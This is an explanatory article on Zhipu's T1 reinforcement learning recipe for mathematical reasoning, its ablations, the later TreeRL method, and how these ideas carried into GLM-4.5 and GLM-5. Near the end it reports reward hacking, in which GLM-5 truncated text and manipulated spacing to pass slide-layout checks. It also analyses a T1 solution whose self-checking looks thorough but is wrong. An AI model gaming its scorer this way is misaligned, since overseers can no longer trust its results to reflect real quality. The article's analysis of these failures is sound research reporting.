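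## How did T1 get large reasoning gains from reinforcement learning?

T1 rewarded correct final answers to hard mathematics problems and had the model attempt each problem many times. Hou and a partly new team published it in January 2025, weeks after finding that ordinary RLHF gained little from extra computing power. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high school students, reinforcement learning raised their largest model's score from 24.9% to 50.6%. But they changed so much at once that the cause of the improvement is uncertain.

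### Learning from flawed solutions

SFT data for mathematics usually contains only clean solutions. Hou and colleagues wanted the model to try approaches and check them, so they made solutions that included false starts. They set aside about 12,000 problems from public datasets, had several language models attempt each one, and compared the results with the known answers. A language model then explained what had gone wrong in the failed attempts and double-checked the successful ones. It used all of this to write one long solution that went from the errors to the right answer. Some of these solutions merely listed one method after another, so the team had a model rewrite them.

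This gave reinforcement learning something to work with, since no reward can reinforce self-checking in a model that never does it.

### Hard problems and many attempts

For reinforcement learning, the team kept about 30,000 problems that a model had solved one to four times in 16 attempts. The model being trained then wrote 64 answers to each problem, compared with the 4 or 8 that Hou's previous study had recommended.

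The extra answers are useful on hard problems, because the model learns nothing from a group without a correct answer. If a model solves a problem once in 16 attempts on average, a group of four answers has a 23% chance of including a correct one, and a group of 64 has a 98% chance.

The team also raised the sampling temperature, which makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often. At the normal temperature of 1.0, the model samples tokens according to its own probabilities. If it gives one token a 90% chance and another 10%, a temperature of 1.2 raises the second token's chance to about 14%.

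### From a right answer to an update

A language model compared each final answer with the known one, and the policy model received 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Each reward then had the other answers' average subtracted from it:

adjusted reward = reward − average reward of the other answers to the same problem

If one of four answers is correct, it gets 1 − 0 = 1, because the other three average 0. Each wrong answer gets 0 − 1/3 = −0.33, because one of the other three is correct. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives rare successes more weight. A single correct answer among 64 would get almost 8 under GRPO but 1 in T1.

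The team gave repetitive, overlong or garbled responses a reward of −1, even if the final answer was right. They needed this rule because everything else in the recipe pushed the model towards variety, including a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy is 0.69 for two equally likely tokens but only 0.06 if one of them has a 99% chance, so the bonus discourages the model from settling on a single way of writing.

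Hou and colleagues also made the KL penalty very weak, with β at 0.0002. At that weight, the padded Beijing itinerary's log ratio of 20 would cost 0.004 points, compared with 2 at 0.1. The reference model also moved during training, with each of its parameters updated as follows:

new reference = α · old reference + (1 − α) · current policy model

The penalty stays small when the model changes slowly, because the reference model catches up. The team also subtracted the other answers' average log ratio from each answer's own, which makes the updates less noisy without changing the penalty's average effect on them.

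### The results in early 2025

The table gives accuracy in percent before and after reinforcement learning. Omni-MATH-500 is a set of 500 olympiad-level problems, and QwQ-32B-Preview was a competing reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Omni-MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B, SFT | 4.1 | 60.2 | 20.0 | 37.2 |
| GLM-4-9B, T1 | 9.2 | 65.8 | 24.4 | 38.1 |
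| Qwen2.5-14B, SFT | 10.3 | 77.2 | 28.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, T1 | 30.5 | 87.4 | 38.6 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, SFT | 24.9 | 83.4 | 34.6 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, T1 | 50.6 | 92.4 | 49.6 | 56.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 90.6 | 46.6 | 58.2 |

The 32B model's 0.6-point lead over QwQ on AIME is negligible, since it amounts to less than a fifth of a question on a 30-question exam. QwQ did better on GPQA, the science test. T1's training data contained almost no science, so its smaller gains on GPQA suggest that some of the reasoning skill carried over.

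The 14B model did worse than Qwen's own chat version on all four tests until reinforcement learning began. Hou and colleagues write that the SFT models already improved on the original chat versions, which is wrong for this model.

These scores soon looked low. In August 2025, the GLM team reported 91.0% on the same AIME questions in *GLM-4.5*.

### Testing the parts of the recipe

The team tested three parts of the recipe separately on the 14B model. Training at a temperature of 0.9 gave 19.1% accuracy on AIME, compared with 29.3% at 1.2 and 24.3% at 1.3. Training at 1.0 or below often collapsed within a few steps. Hou and colleagues suggest that a model sampling at low temperature can't stop repeating itself once it starts, because it rarely produces a coherent answer that training could reinforce. AIME accuracy fell to 11.5% when they used min-p sampling, which excludes tokens much less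 likely than the top choice.

More answers per problem also helped. The GPQA score rose by about 6 points with 64 answers per problem and by about 3 with 4. The model also earned more reward at the same distance from the reference model. However, the team held the number of problems constant, so the run with 64 answers used far more computing power. The test doesn't show whether using that computing power on more problems would have helped more.

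The penalty for bad text kept training stable. Without it, 16.3% of answers to MATH-500 were too long by step 120, and accuracy had fallen to 76.4%. With it, 1.6% were too long and accuracy was 81.2%. Hou and colleagues report no separate tests of the entropy bonus, the moving reference model or the flawed solutions in the SFT data.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Reinforcement learning also made T1's answers longer, so Hou and colleagues tested whether the extra reasoning was useful. They cut off each of T1's solutions after 10% of its length, then 20%, and so on, and had the base model write a final answer from each fragment. Many earlier studies of inference scaling, or spending more computing power on answering, had instead used methods like Best-of-N. For the 32B model, AIME accuracy rose from 24% with the shortest fragments to 50% with the full reasoning.

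They then repeated the test with versions of the model from different points in training and capped the reasoning at various lengths. The fully trained model's AIME score rose from about 30% with the tightest cap to 50% with the loosest. The SFT model and a version 30% of the way through reinforcement learning gained very little from a looser cap. Extra tokens therefore help only once the model has learned how to use them, for example by finding a mistake and trying another method.

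The fragments in this test were cut from longer solutions, so they may do worse than solutions of the same length from a model trained to be brief. The results show that the later reasoning contributes to T1's answers, but not how much reasoning a problem requires.

The team also looked for individual steps that turned the base model's answer from wrong to right. They found 108 on AIME and 126 on Omni-MATH-500. Words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternate" were frequent in these steps. This fits the idea that reconsidering helps, but such words may also be common in T1's unproductive steps.

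### What made the difference?

Compared with the scaling study, T1 rewarded correct answers instead of using a learned reward model, used many more answers per problem, chose harder problems and started from different SFT data. It also used different base models, which may matter more than the other changes. T1's large gains came only with Qwen2.5. With the 9B GLM-4 model, the only starting point the two studies share, T1's gains were modest too. It gained 5.6 points on MATH-500 and 0.9 on GPQA, no clear advance on the scaling study's 9B model.

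Qwen2.5 may have had more mathematical ability for the training to bring out. The Qwen models were also larger, and the 32B model could write answers of up to 16,384 tokens, compared with 10,240 for the other two. T1 therefore can't show whether its recipe reversed the earlier finding that larger models gain less.

A later study gives a rough idea of how much the number of answers matters. In *TreeRL*, Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B on T1's public SFT data and then used correctness rewards with 16 answers per problem, a quarter as many as in T1. AIME accuracy rose by 11.6 points and MATH-500 accuracy by 5.0, roughly half of T1's gains of 20.2 and 10.2. The runs also differed in length limits and training problems, so the number of answers probably explains only part of the gap.

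The ByteDance results also support the switch to correctness rewards. Hou and colleagues note in T1 that a trained reward model is generally considered better because it is easier to optimize, but they found that rewarding correctness worked well and reduced reward hacking.

Models can also reach such scores by training on another model's output. In the TreeRL tests, a 7B Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model scored 55.9% on AIME before any further training, which was higher than T1's 32B model. However, R1 itself gained much of its ability through reinforcement learning.

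### A right answer from wrong reasoning

A correctness reward does not measure how the model reached its answer. Hou and colleagues give an AIME solution as an example of T1 checking its work, but the solution contains a serious mistake.

The problem concerns all rectangular boxes with surface area 54 and volume 23. It asks for the smallest sphere that could hold any of them, so the sphere has to fit the box with the *longest* diagonal. With sides a, b and c, that means finding the largest value of a² + b² + c². T1 looks for the smallest value instead. It assumes that two sides are equal, which gives

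a³ − 27a + 46 = (a − 2)(a² + 2a − 23) = 0

The positive solutions are a = 2 and a = −1 + 2√6, or about 3.9. T1 tries a = 2, which gives the box (2, 2, 23/4), for which a² + b² + c² is about 41.1. The squared radius is a quarter of that, exactly 657/64. The exam requires the sum of the numerator and denominator, so the correct answer is 657 + 64 = 721, which T1 reaches.

T1 never returns to the second solution of its equation, which gives about 32.7, less than the 41.1 it repeatedly claims is the minimum. The value 41.1 is actually the maximum, so T1 found the right box while wrongly looking for the minimum. Had it found the true minimum, the squared radius would have been irrational, and T1 could not have given the required fraction.

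In training, this solution would have earned the full reward of 1, and the update would have made its false claims more likely along with its correct algebra. The example shows that a model can appear to check its work, and even write "Wait, let's make sure we've considered all possibilities", without finding its mistake. We can't tell from one example how often this happens.

### TreeRL scores the steps

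TreeRL gives each step its own reward without training a separate process reward model. The policy model first writes six answers to a problem. It then goes back to the two tokens in each answer where it was least certain and writes two new continuations from each. This produces 30 answers in total, many with the same beginning.

The value V of a step is the share of correct answers among those that pass through it. Its reward is

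R = [ (V − V of all answers) + (V − V of the previous step) ] / √n

where n is the number of answers that pass through the step. Suppose 30% of all answers are correct, and a step leads to three answers, two of them correct. If two of the five answers through the previous step were correct, the new step gets (0.37 + 0.27) / √3, or about 0.37. A step that leads only to one wrong answer from the same point gets −0.3 − 0.4 = −0.7.

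Hou and colleagues compared TreeRL with generating 16 separate answers, which takes a similar number of tokens. Averaged over six mathematics and programming benchmarks, the 14B model scored 44.5 with TreeRL and 41.6 with separate answers, and the 9B GLM model scored 29.3 and 27.2, respectively.

However, TreeRL also trained on nearly twice as many answers. When the team used only 16 of the 30, the 14B model's average fell to about 41.3, no better than with ordinary sampling, so step rewards alone brought no visible benefit. TreeRL also generated answers about half as fast. It also would not have solved the problem with the box, because it values a step by the final answers that follow, and T1's false step led to a correct answer.

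### What reappeared in GLM-4.5 and GLM-5

Several of T1's ideas reappeared in the company's main models. The table compares how T1, *GLM-4.5* and *GLM-5* describe reinforcement learning for reasoning.

| Part of the recipe | T1 | GLM-4.5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | Solved 1 to 4 times in 16 | Later stage: never in 8 attempts, at least once in 512 | GLM-4.7 rarely or never solves them, but stronger models do |
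| Answers per problem | 64 | Not stated | 32 |
| Temperature | Fixed and high | Raised when rewards level off | Not stated |
| KL penalty | Weak, moving reference | None | None |
| Comparison | Average of the other answers | GRPO | GRPO |

Not all of these can be credited to T1. Neither report cites it, and the GLM-4.5 team credits another recipe, Polaris, when describing its temperature method. But Hou and Xin Lv, who are listed first and second on T1, were tech leads on both models, so the team knew about T1.

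Hard problems became more important in GLM-4.5. In tests on a smaller model, the team found that AIME scores levelled off when it trained on moderately difficult problems but kept rising after a switch to very hard ones. The team also found that training with short answers first and longer ones later did lasting damage, so it allowed answers of up to 64,000 tokens from the start.

GLM-5's SFT data for programming and agent tasks also included flawed solutions. The mistakes stayed in the model's context but were excluded from the training loss, so the model could learn to recover from errors without learning to make them. Hou and colleagues don't describe this improvement in T1.

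Neither report mentions an entropy bonus, and both teams removed the KL penalty from reasoning training. For GLM-5, something similar came back at the end. After several stages of reinforcement learning, the model had lost some of its earlier skills, so the team trained it to match its own earlier versions. For each token, the training signal was

log( π_teacher / π )

where π_teacher is the earlier version's probability. This is the log ratio from the KL penalty with the sign reversed, and with a specialist version of the model in place of the SFT model. The team could therefore let the model change freely at first and repair the damage later.

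### Human preferences and safety

GLM-4.5's training still used human judgment alongside correctness rewards. A further stage of general training used about 5,000 prompts and a reward model based on people's preferences. Annotators considered instruction following, safety and factual correctness, among other things. The team combined this reward with AI models' judgments and fixed rules. It also collected prompts that were likely to trigger language mixing or repetition, because these faults appeared in less than 1% of ordinary outputs and would otherwise rarely have come up in training.

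For GLM-5, the team used answers written by human experts as examples of good style, because training only on machine-written answers tended to make the writing wordy and formulaic. GLM-5's general training aimed at correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on particular tasks. Rewards came from rules and two kinds of reward model, one of which the team considered more vulnerable to reward hacking.

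Reward hacking also occurred when programs did the scoring. When the team trained GLM-5 to make presentation slides, the model learned to satisfy the layout measurements by cutting off text that didn't fit and manipulating the spacing, without actually improving the layout. The team fixed the scoring software and, for some programming tasks, had an AI agent check in advance for possible shortcuts.

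The GLM-4.5 team tested the model's safety with SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. GLM-4.5 scored 89.9%, close to GPT-4.1's 89.7%. Its lowest result was 77.4%, on unfairness and bias. The test measures whether a model can recognize the safe option, but not whether it would refuse a harmful request or behave safely when using tools as an agent.

The GLM-5 report mentions no safety criteria for training and includes no safety tests, although it does report that the model scored 43.2 on CyberGym, a test of cybersecurity skills, up from GLM-4.7's 23.5. The company may have done safety work that it left out of the report. But GLM-5 was built to act for long periods with little supervision, and outsiders can't judge from the published results how safely it does so.
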